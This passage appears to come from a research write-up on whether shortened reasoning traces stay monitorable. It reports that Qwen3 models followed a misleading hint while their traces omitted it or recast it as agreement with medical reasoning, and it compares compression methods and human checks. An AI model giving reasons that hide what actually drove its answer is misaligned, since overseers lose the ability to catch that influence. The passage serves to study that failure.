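The influence became harder to detect in two ways. Qwen3-8B mentioned the misleading sentence less often. Among its responses that gave the suggested answer, the share whose trace appeared to ignore the sentence rose from 6 to 40 per cent. Qwen3-4B more often presented the sentence as agreeing with a conclusion supposedly reached on medical grounds, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma". A reader would see the sentence mentioned but have little reason to suspect that it had decided the answer.

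How much a trace had been shortened predicted the loss of information better than its final length did. Heavily compressed traces from Olmo3-7B were longer than some from Qwen3-8B but much less revealing. A minimum length, such as 500 tokens, would therefore not guarantee that a trace remains informative.

Earlier evidence on length penalties also conflicts. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that it declined in simple tasks.

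There is less evidence about human readers. Tang and colleagues asked five experts to compare traces shortened by their program and by an older one. The experts strongly preferred the new program's traces at high compression. But they never compared these with the full traces, and a preference does not show that they could find mistakes. A direct test would be to give people full and shortened traces, some containing a planted error, and record how often and how quickly they found it. The shorter trace for the problem about the cube of 97 is quicker to read, but anyone checking it has to do the multiplication themselves.
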